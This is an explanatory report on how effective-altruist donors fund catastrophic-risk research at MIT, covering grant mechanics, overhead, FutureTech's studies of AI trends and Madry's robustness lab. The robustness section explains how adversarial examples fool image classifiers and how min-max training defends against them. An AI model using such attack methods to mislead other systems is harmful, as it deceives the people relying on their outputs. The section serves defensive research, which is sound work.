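# Effective-altruist philanthropy and catastrophic-risk research at MIT

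## The funders, the MIT groups and how the money reaches them

Since 2019, several research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have received money from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a social movement that puts unusual weight on events that could kill a large share of humanity. The donors have paid for studies of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading, work on making AI systems do what people intend (known as alignment), and research on preventing engineered pandemics. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Another, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), campaigns on the dangers of AI and pays for research and fellowships.

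### Why these donors rank AI and pandemics high

Effective altruism developed around 2010, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, and they compare causes before they compare charities. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained how it makes this comparison in an essay by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. A cause scores well if it affects many individuals deeply, if other philanthropists put little money into it, and if more money would bring progress.

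Advanced AI and engineered pandemics pass the first test almost by definition, since the worst outcomes would reach nearly everyone alive, and many effective altruists also count the people who would otherwise have lived later. On neglect, Berger argues that competition leaves safety work underfunded, because a company at the frontier of AI or biotechnology is rewarded immediately for moving fast, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by other people. Progress is harder to assess, because nobody can measure a fall in the chance of a catastrophic bioterrorist attack the way a funder fighting lead poisoning can measure lead in a population's blood. Berger concedes that formal cost-effectiveness calculations are less useful for such grants, and that staff rely more on intermediate goals and on ranking proposals against one another. The case for any one grant to an MIT lab therefore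 depends heavily on the judgement of the funder's staff.

### From Good Ventures to a university account

Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no full-time staff and pays for grants that others find. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By November 2025, Open Philanthropy had helped the couple give away over $4 billion.

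An investigator on the funder's staff first examines the university's proposal. Once it has conditional approval, the investigator tells the applicant and brings in a grants team, which collects the legal and practical details. The funder then formally recommends the grant to another organization, because the company that employs the staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving sent its recommendations to outside partners such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The latter is a charity that holds donor-advised funds, accounts whose donors give up legal ownership of the money but advise on where it goes. The partner ran its own legal checks, decided whether to make the grant, and paid it. Coefficient Giving describes nearly the same process today, except that the National Philanthropic Trust or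 an affiliate, Coefficient Giving Advisors, may also pay. In 2023 the last stage took a median of 52 days for universities and 25 for other American nonprofits, by Open Philanthropy's count.

The payer formally decides whether to make a grant, but in practice Coefficient Giving's staff do. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, over 99 percent of the grants it has recommended have gone through. The Silicon Valley foundation sometimes requires annual reports for its own compliance, but Coefficient Giving advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible because its staff typically never see them. Programme officers follow a project mainly through phone calls and direct questions.

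Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons for dropping the name Open Philanthropy. For most of its history the organisation had worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders thought the two were the same organisation. By early 2025 work with other donors had become a core activity. People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. The word "open" fit less well than it had in the early years, when staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice they dropped as the organisation grew. When it changed its name, the organisation also turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join.

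The organisation's donors other than Good Ventures have probably mattered little to MIT so far. They gave over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that their money had gone mostly to global health.

### The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn's fund

"Effective-altruist-aligned" describes Open Philanthropy well, since it came out of a charity evaluator and ranks causes by the movement's own tests. The label fits FLI less exactly. FLI shares the movement's worries and many of its people, but is better described as close to the movement than as part of it. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, founded FLI with three others in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. They started with those dangers rather than choosing them by comparing causes such as AI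 and malaria. FLI also campaigns in public, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Its largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rather than from Good Ventures.

Tallinn gives separately through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where evaluators assess applications and software converts their judgements into recommended sums. The fund's list of awards from 2019 to 2026 includes only one to MIT, $223,000 from Tallinn in the second half of 2023 for general support of Tegmark's research group. Tallinn and Tegmark had founded FLI together nine years earlier. The fund has given more to organisations close to MIT but legally separate from it, including SecureBio and SecureDNA, which have roots in an MIT biologist's work, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment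 Initiative.

The same list shows that these donors overlap closely. FLI received six awards through the fund in 2019 and 2020, worth a total of $640,000, and from 2023 it is also listed as a funder of other recipients. In the 2026 round, Moskovitz co-funded many awards with Tallinn. Tallinn's fund may therefore not be a very independent alternative to Open Philanthropy for an MIT group.

### The recipients at MIT

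Tegmark's group aside, five MIT groups have been the main recipients in catastrophic-risk research:

- FutureTech, under Neil Thompson, studies trends in computing and AI and their effects on the economy.
- Aleksander Madry's lab works on robustness, meaning how to keep a model's answers right when someone alters the input to mislead it.
- The Algorithmic Alignment Group, under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.
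- Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's group at the MIT Media Lab, works on the engineering of evolving organisms and on defences against engineered pandemics.
- MIT AI Alignment is a student group that introduces other students to research on AI risk.

### Grants, gifts and overhead

Money enters MIT as a sponsored grant or as a gift, and the difference affects how much of it a lab can spend. *Gifts vs. Grants*, a training session for MIT research administrators (Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues, 2017), explained how the university tells the two apart. A sponsored grant pays for a stated piece of work. It typically has a detailed budget, a fixed period and required reports, and MIT returns any unspent money. A gift may name a topic, but it leaves MIT some discretion over the spending and sets no deadline. The donor receives little in return beyond thanks and perhaps a name on a fund.

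The law does not define a gift precisely. In a 1960 tax case, the US Supreme Court said a gift proceeds from "detached and disinterested generosity" and declined to define it further. MIT's counsel also described an intermediate case, in which a donor gets regular meetings with researchers and detailed accounts but no economic return. Counsel said this money is not a gift but still incurs the lower charges that apply to gifts.

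By these tests, most Coefficient Giving awards look like sponsored grants. Most have a termination date, and grantees must return unspent money from a restricted grant unless they get an extension. But some awards have no end date, and the funder prefers calls to written reports, which is more typical of a gift donor. The funder's general rules don't show how MIT classified a particular award.

Indirect costs, or overhead, are the part of an award that a university takes for buildings, administration and other shared expenses. MIT charges them as a percentage on top of a project's direct costs. MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* lists the on-campus rate as 62 percent for fiscal 2026, up from a low of 50.6 percent in 2020. On federal awards, the rate does not apply to some spending, such as tuition and equipment. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*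 allows universities at most 10 percent of direct costs, and the funder's guidance to institutions calls this limit "non-negotiable".

In 2017, MIT's overhead charge on gifts depended on how the money was spent. MIT charged its full research rate, then 59 percent, on the salaries of research and administrative staff. It charged 10 percent on graduate research assistants, materials, travel and equipment, and nothing on faculty pay or fellowships.

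If an award is worth $1 million and an overhead rate of *r* applies to every dollar of direct cost, the lab can spend $1,000,000 / (1 + *r*).

| Form of the $1 million award | Overhead rate | Reaches the lab | Goes to overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored research grant at MIT's full rate (fiscal 2026) | 62% | $617,000 | $383,000 |
| Sponsored research grant under Coefficient Giving's cap | 10% | $909,000 | $91,000 |
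| Gift spent on research staff (2017 rates) | 59% | $629,000 | $371,000 |
| Gift spent on graduate assistants and materials (2017 rates) | 10% | $909,000 | $91,000 |
| Gift spent on fellowships (2017 rates) | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |

A gift gives a lab more to spend than a grant of the same size only for some kinds of spending. If the gift pays for research staff, the lab is left with little more than it would get from a grant at the full rate. The charges on such a gift would also exceed Coefficient Giving's cap, and MIT would have to cover the difference under the rule that Canizares and colleagues described.

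The capped grant has a cost that the table does not show. At a 62 percent overhead rate, $909,000 of direct spending requires about $564,000 of overhead. The award supplies $91,000, leaving a gap of about $473,000. MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs* requires other funds to cover the gap, a mix of central money and whatever the department can find. MIT (2025) told its research administrators that the university has allotted money for this to its schools each year since fiscal 2024. Finance Help's *Under-Recovery*, on a help site for researchers, says that lead researchers in most cases no longer have to contribute. The central money is meant for faculty, so a group led by a research scientist may need a dean to make an exception.

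A Coefficient Giving grant therefore pays for nearly 50% more research than a grant of the same size at the full overhead rate, and MIT contributes up to 47 cents for every dollar the funder gives. In that sense MIT co-funds this research, though no grant announcement lists it as a co-funder.

Most of the money that reaches the lab is spent on people. Direct costs include stipends for graduate students and pay for research staff and postdoctoral researchers, according to MIT (2026). Much of this is soft money, which lasts only as long as outside awards do. When a grant ends, a research scientist or postdoc may lose their job, unlike a tenured professor.

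Both kinds of money have become scarcer at MIT. According to a letter in the student newspaper, The Tech (2026), campus research charged to federal grants fell 16 percent, and the tax on the endowment's returns rose from 1.4 to 8 percent. Lost research revenue, according to the letter, directly reduces the money available for graduate assistants' stipends. A philanthropic grant can replace a stipend that a federal agency used to pay, but with overhead capped at 10 percent, it replaces very little of the overhead, and MIT's central budget, now under strain, must cover the rest.

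### What public grant records leave out

Open Philanthropy's old database lists seven awards under MIT's name. Four are for research on AI trends, and one is for research on adversarial robustness. A sixth, for $85,000, paid for a journalist's course development. The seventh, for pneumonia diagnostics at MIT's cancer institute, is unrelated to catastrophic risk, so the total of all seven overstates the money for AI and engineered pandemics.

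The list can also understate it. Each entry gives a title, a field and an amount, but not whether the money was a gift or a grant, and there is no entry for Sculpting Evolution. Money that passes through an intermediary appears under the intermediary's name. One intermediary is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires staff and buys services for university groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, which names the receiving charity for each award, shows that the Existential Risk Laboratory in Chicago received its 2023 award through the University of Chicago and its 2026 award through BERI. A search for the university as recipient would therefore find only the 2023 award.

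At the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective-altruist grantmaker, 52 of 327 grantees, whose grants totalled $1.41 million, had asked to be left out of its public reports (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Published papers are an unreliable guide to who received funding, because Coefficient Giving lets grantees choose whether to name it as a funder. Since the renaming, each of its funds displays featured grants in place of the shared database, although the organisation still commits to publishing basic information about every grant by default.

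MIT's accounts do not fill the gap, because the university records gifts and sponsored grants as separate categories of revenue, and a total for sponsored research leaves out the gifts. The best measure of a lab's dependence on one funder would be the share of its yearly budget that the funder supplies. A grant database lists the funder's awards but not the lab's budget. An award also often covers several years, and the lab may return part of it.

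## FutureTech: $20 million for research on AI trends

Between November 2020 and January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended four awards to MIT, totalling $20,339,360, for research by Neil Thompson, the economist and computer scientist who leads FutureTech. Open Philanthropy filed all four under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, although their stated purpose was to model "the trends and impacts of AI and computing".

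### From a pilot to a lab

| Date | Amount | Term | What the funder said it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $550,688 | Not stated | Three research projects |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | Four years | New staff and a larger lab |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | Four years | More of the same research |
| January 2025 | $3,600,000 | None stated | More of the same research, as a gift |

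Open Philanthropy started with a pilot, which Luke Muehlhauser investigated for the funder. Thompson was to learn how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on how well machine-learning methods perform and how much computing they use, and estimate the cost of building systems with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. His group has worked on versions of all three problems ever since.

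The next award was 24 times as large. According to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*, Thompson would use it to hire staff and expand his lab. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)* records an additional, smaller grant over four years. If MIT spread both grants evenly over their terms, the group received about $4 million a year from mid-2023. Open Philanthropy called the 2025 award a gift, which usually carries fewer conditions than a grant.

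MIT described the 2022 grant in economic terms. *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, an announcement from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), said the group aimed to understand computing trends that help or threaten "our ability to sustain economic growth". The approaching end of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, inspired Thompson. The announcement did not mention catastrophic risk. The funder described the same research differently, and this difference later contributed to an argument about whether the money was well spent.

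MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*, an undated profile that lists publications up to June 2026, credits FutureTech with over 110 researchers and over $25 million in funding. It dates the group's founding to 2019, three years before the announced launch. Open Philanthropy's four awards would make up at most about four fifths of that $25 million. Even the $4 million a year from the two overlapping grants comes to under $40,000 per researcher before overhead, so many of the 110 are probably students, part-timers or people paid by someone else.

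Besides Open Philanthropy, MIT FutureTech lists as supporters the National Science Foundation, the consultancy Accenture, IBM, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and an MIT partnership with the US Air Force. Even management jobs have depended on grants. *MIT FutureTech are hiring for a Head of Operations role* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. The job called for at least five to seven years' experience, and the advertisement offered a one-year term "based on grant funding".

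### How fast algorithms improve

A developer can make a better AI model by using more computation, or "compute", to train it, or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress matters for regulation because several proposals would control AI through hardware, for instance by requiring developers to report any training run above a set amount of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that such controls may weaken if developers need less and less compute to build a dangerous system.

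Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure the speed of this progress. They collected published results for over 400 language models on three standard bodies of text, and had enough information to use about 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They began with a known formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

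*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then increase *N* and *D* for models from later years, treating each model as if it were larger, and trained on more text, than it really was. They measure algorithmic progress by the growth in *N* and *D* that best fits the data.

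Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective text add. If better methods double the effective number of parameters every *T*ₙ months and the effective amount of text every *T*ₔ months, they double effective compute every 1/(1/*T*ₙ + 1/*T*ₔ) months. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the statistical model on data held out of the fit and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months.

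The range around that number is wide, and it widened before publication. The March 2024 preprint gave a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave an interval of 2 to 22 months, even at a lower confidence level of 90 percent.

If the halving time is eight months, a developer could match the performance of a model at a legal compute threshold four years later with one 64th of the compute. At 22 months, the saving would be between four- and fivefold. At two months, it would be nearly 17 million-fold, which is absurd, and Ho and colleagues were themselves sceptical of the fast end of their range. Legislators could conclude from the study that thresholds go out of date, but the range is too wide to establish how often to revise them.

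Ho and colleagues also extrapolated their trend from 2014 to 2023 and got an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. They warned that they had not seen a gain that large in their data, and that some methods might help only in very large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, followed up that warning with experiments. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed or replaced one component at a time. For each change, they measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers displaced. Multiplying the individual reductions would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues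 then added other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested themselves, but could still account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They found most of the missing progress by varying the size of the models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to 2023 training budgets, this trend gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training text, which developers adopted after a 2022 study, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6. The total is roughly 3,360-fold, between a sixth and a seventh of the earlier estimate.

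On this account, how much a developer gains from better algorithms depends on how much compute it has. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over a decade brought perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law alone would have given. They infer that a shortage of chips or energy, or legal limits on compute, could also slow algorithmic progress. This partly answers the worry about hardware controls, because small developers would gain less from new methods than the eight-month figure suggests.

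The same work also shows that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all share one improvement, which makes each twice as efficient as a plain transformer of the same size. The series appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with size. But it shows no progress when compared with a plain transformer, because that advantage stays at a factor of two. A quoted rate of algorithmic progress is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster names the baseline.

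I would not put much weight on the exact multipliers.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to much larger compute budgets, so a small error in its slope would change the answer a lot. Both studies also stop at 2023 and cover only the first stage of training, so they leave out the reinforcement learning behind newer reasoning models. Other researchers have estimated that this reinforcement learning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

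Ho and colleagues name no funder for their paper. Seven of the nine authors worked at Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and three at FutureTech, with Tamay Besiroglu at both. Open Philanthropy's awards to MIT may have paid for some of Thompson's part of the work, but the paper doesn't show this. Six of the follow-up's seven authors were at FutureTech. In that paper, Gundlach and colleagues state that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures funded the work, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported two of the authors.

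### When automating a vision task pays

FutureTech's second line of research is on how quickly firms will replace workers with AI. Earlier studies had mostly counted the tasks that AI might be able to do. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a firm would save money by automating those tasks. They studied only computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers understood its costs better.

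Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained model could do the checking and save about $14,000 a year in wages. At the study's discount rate of 5 percent, five years of that saving are worth about $64,000 today. The cheapest system they considered, with free data and computing, would cost about $720,000 over the same period. On those figures, a bakery would need more than 50 bakers before the system paid for itself.

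To repeat this comparison across the American economy, the researchers picked 420 tasks that depend on vision from a government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. They surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate a worker has to be, collecting an average of nine answers per task. The required accuracy determines how much training data a system needs, which in turn determines the data and computing costs. They added $1,765,000 to build each system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. A task counts as worth automating if the total cost is lower than what the firm pays people to do it.

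Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of pay in American businesses outside farming. Automation would save firms money on only 23 percent of that, or 0.4 percent of all pay. Svanberg and colleagues concluded that job losses from AI would be substantial but gradual, leaving time for retraining.

That conclusion depends heavily on the engineering cost, which came from a single case study of a different kind of project, time-series prediction. Changing one cost assumption at a time never raised the share above 33 percent, but assuming the cheapest system raised it to 49 percent. A firm that can now use a general-purpose model with little custom training is closer to the cheapest case, so 49 percent is probably the better guide today. Svanberg and colleagues also found that services shared between many firms would make more tasks worth automating.

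*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) drops the earlier assumption that a firm automates a task either completely or not at all. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and people do the rest. The last few points of accuracy are very expensive, so partial automation can be cheaper than either extreme. The study reuses cost figures from Svanberg and colleagues and uses ChatGPT for its initial estimates of each task's complexity.

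The 2024 study's funding statement names only the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, so Open Philanthropy apparently did not pay for it. One author worked at IBM. The study builds on Thompson's earlier research into the costs of deep learning, a subject the 2020 pilot covered, so the philanthropic money may have paid for some of the groundwork.

### The AI Risk Repository

MIT FutureTech's most direct work on risk is the AI Risk Repository, a public database it launched in 2024 with over 700 entries. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,725 entries from 74 documents in its latest version, from March 2026. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues wanted to bring order to a field in which people use the same word for different dangers. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens.

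They compiled the database from other people's lists of AI risks. Their search and first round of expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and two reviewers screened titles and abstracts, stopping after 7,945 records, when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything useful. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public later suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified. The team copied each risk as its author had described it, then sorted it.

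The team sorts the risks in the database using two schemes. The first classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. The second has seven broad domains, including discrimination, misinformation and system failures, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The team developed each scheme by revising an existing classification until it fit the risks in the database.

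Slattery and colleagues found that the average document covered only 8 of the 24 narrower domains. Just 7 percent of the documents discussed dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, and 13 percent of the risks the researchers coded arose before a system's release. A company that relied on one published list would therefore probably miss whole categories of harm.

The repository gives each description of a danger its own entry, even when many documents describe the same one, so the total of 1,725 reflects how much people have written about AI risk more than how many separate risks there are. The team discarded 87 entries from one of the schemes because they did not describe a risk. The repository includes no estimates of how likely or severe the risks are, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

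According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, members of the same team surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, asking them to rate the likelihood and severity of 24 risks over three rounds. They published the results in June 2026.

Slattery and colleagues say that Coefficient Giving funded the repository and had no role in its design, analysis or reporting, but they do not say which award paid for it. Several of the main contributors, including the corresponding author, were at the University of Queensland, so some of the money may have come from outside the four MIT awards. Another co-author worked for the Future of Life Institute.

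### The dispute over $16.7 million

In 2024 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked whether FutureTech was worth the $16.7 million it had received by then from its first three awards. The member had looked at the lab's research, picked out two papers, and saw little in them that would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

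Two people replied at some length. One, who disclosed ties to FutureTech, objected that the grants were for modelling trends in AI and computing, which informs safety work but is not itself safety work. This person added that Open Philanthropy's money had not funded either paper, and that MIT would spend the grants over several years, so much of the research had not yet been done. The other agreed that the two papers were flawed and of little use against existential risk, but praised different work by Thompson, including the language-model study. This commenter considered forecasts of AI progress valuable, and more so when they came from someone with recognised academic standing.

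The original writer accepted that old papers were an imperfect guide to what the lab would produce, but thought they were still some evidence. The writer also considered "AI safety grants" a fair name for awards the funder itself had filed under risks from advanced AI.

The critic's question about what the awards did about AI risk was reasonable, because Open Philanthropy had cited that risk to justify them, even if MIT advertised a project on economic growth. But forecasting can help with AI risk without making any particular system safer, and the research since 2024 supports the defenders on this point. The work by Gundlach and colleagues, whose funding statement ties it to this donor, is relevant to whether limits on compute would hold. It is also relevant to forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress that they list among those assuming smooth gains in efficiency.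 The repository and the expert survey deal with AI risk directly.

But if a paper counts only when it acknowledges Open Philanthropy, as the defenders argue, then the language-model study doesn't count either. Most of its authors were at Epoch, which also suggests that good forecasting of this kind does not need a large university lab, although a university's name may help the work reach people who would ignore an independent group.

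Some evidence supports that last point. According to MIT FutureTech, the bipartisan task force on AI in the US House of Representatives cited the group's research in its recommendations. Thompson's profile says that he has presented to congressional staff, the Federal Reserve and the Pentagon. These accounts come from the lab and the university themselves, and they show that officials heard the research but don't show that it changed a decision.

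A lot of FutureTech's other work has little to do with catastrophe. Its website features research on how judges use Wikipedia, how venture capital firms behave after a company goes public, and how AI changed the opening moves of professional Go players. Some of this work may predate the grants, and other funders may have paid for it. A paper from March 2026 describes a way to improve the reasoning of language models by having them compete against themselves. A donor worried about advanced AI might have mixed feelings about that research, regardless of who funded it.

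The criticism that this research is irrelevant looks weaker now than it did in 2024, but it is still unclear whether the research was worth the money. The funder does not explain on its public grant pages why the work needed $13 million in 2022, or what results would have justified a smaller sum. Without a breakdown of spending by project, outsiders cannot work out what the repository or the study of algorithms cost.

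### After the four-year grant

The 2022 grant ran out in March 2026, counting from its award date. The January 2025 gift appears to be the group's latest award, and no renewal seems to have been announced. This is weak evidence that there is no renewal, since the funder's public listings are incomplete and new awards may take time to appear.

The group kept some of the funder's support after its larger grant ended in March. The 2023 grant runs until about July 2027, and the gift may have no end date. But the 2023 grant provides only about $730,000 a year, compared with $3.3 million a year from the grant that ended. Unless the gift, an unannounced renewal or another donor fills the gap, the lab will have much less money to pay the staff it hired under the larger grant.

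## Grants for robustness and alignment research

Open Philanthropy gave far less to MIT's research on AI systems than to FutureTech's research on trends. In February 2021 it recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Madry's work on robustness. In April 2022 it included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, in a large round of alignment grants.

### Adversarial examples and robust training

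A neural network that labels a photo correctly may mislabel it after someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. The attacker works out whether making each pixel lighter or darker pushes the network towards a mistake, and the effects of these small changes add up.

Suppose a simple classifier measures each pixel's brightness relative to mid-grey, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. A picture of a cat has one bright pixel with a value of 1 and 100 faint background pixels at 0.05 each. Classifier A gives every pixel a weight of 1, so its total is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can darken all 101, which lowers the total by 10.1 to −4.1 and changes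 the answer to "dog". Classifier B ignores the background, so its total is only 1, but the attacker can't lower it below 0.9 and the answer stays "cat".

A standard measure of error, or loss, for a total of *s* is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). It is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong.

| Classifier | Total, original picture | Loss, original picture | Total under attack | Loss under attack |
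|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (uses every pixel) | 6 | 0.002 | −4.1 | 4.12 |
| B (uses one pixel) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

Ordinary training would select A because it has the lower loss on the original picture. Robust training selects B because it has the lower loss under attack, even though B is less confident without an attack.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this choice as a min-max problem:

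min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's adjustable numbers and *L* the loss. The attacker adds a change *δ*, chosen from a set *S* of permitted changes, such as 0.1 per pixel in the example above. E is the average over all pictures. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the most damaging change, and the developer solves the outer one by finding the network with the lowest average loss under such changes. If the loss is small even for the most damaging change, no change in *S* can make the network fail.

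Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it. They started from a random permitted change, moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the loss, pulled back any pixel that had gone past the limit, and repeated. They then trained the network on the altered picture. For a few pictures, they restarted this search 100,000 times and kept reaching similar losses. Based on these results from their own networks, they conjectured, but did not prove, that other attacks using the same kind of information would do little better.

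Madry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits still labelled more than 89 percent correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On small colour photos in ten categories, the figure was 46 percent, rising to 64 percent when the attacker could not see inside the network. They nevertheless concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited other researchers to attack theirs.

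### Why Open Philanthropy paid for it

Open Philanthropy said it made the MIT grant to support robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It had given a fuller explanation for an earlier $100,000 gift to Stanford, which supported the computer scientist Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy argued that security researchers test how a trained model performs in the worst case, and that this was a promising way to make sure models were "doing the right thing" in general. A powerful system that behaves well on average could still do great harm if someone found a rare input that made it misbehave. Daniel Dewey investigated the Stanford gift and later investigated the MIT grant with Catherine Olsson.

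The funder also wanted to influence the field. It expected that more funding for safety-relevant areas would move machine-learning research in a helpful direction, and it described the Stanford gift as a small nudge.

Several larger grants followed. Good Ventures lists $330,000 for Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Robin Jia at the University of Southern California received $320,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California* page, which copies the funder's record. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for Cihang Xie at UC Santa Cruz.

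Three more awards went to people who had worked with Madry at MIT. Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar each received $330,792 at Stanford, and Ludwig Schmidt received $730,000 at the University of Washington. Tsipras and Schmidt had co-written the 2017 paper, and Santurkar had been a doctoral student in Madry's lab. The three awards total about $1.39 million, almost as much as Madry's grant, so about half of the funder's support for this group of researchers went to universities other than MIT.

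### What Madry's lab published

The lab already had public funding. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which Madry co-wrote, credits the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with supporting his work. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), which came out after the grant began, credits Open Philanthropy alongside the NSF, DARPA, the US Air Force, and doctoral fellowships from Google and Facebook. That paper describes how to change a rule that a trained image classifier follows, for example so that it ignores a misleading feature, without collecting much new data.

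Much of the lab's other work during the three-year grant was also only loosely related to robust training. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) examines how a model's answer depends on the examples in its training data. Its method predicts what a model would answer about one picture if a developer trained it on only part of the data. The method gives each training example a weight, and the sum of the weights for the included examples often predicts the answer well. Researchers can use the weights to find answers that depend on a handful of examples, or test pictures that have leaked into the training data. This helps explain a model's mistakes but does not stop an attacker from causing them.

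Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues used adversarial examples as a defence in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). They change a photo invisibly before its owner posts it, so that an AI image editor produces unrealistic results when someone tries to alter it. They accept that nobody can prevent malicious editing completely and aim to make it harder, which is more modest than the 2017 goal of secure networks. *VETO* (2026) describes a way to protect images from the latest editing systems, and cites the 2023 method among several others.

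Many funders supported this work at once, so outsiders cannot attribute most of these papers to any one of them. Open Philanthropy's money probably gave Madry some freedom to pursue questions his federal awards did not cover, but there is little sign that it changed the lab's direction.

### From the lab to OpenAI

Madry went to OpenAI before the three-year grant ended. In 2023 he set up its Preparedness team, which was to evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before release, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. This was very close to what Open Philanthropy hoped robustness researchers would work on. OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Reuters reported in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Madry was working on a "very important research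 project". Fortune (2025) described the new role as related to AI reasoning, a field that mainly makes models more capable.

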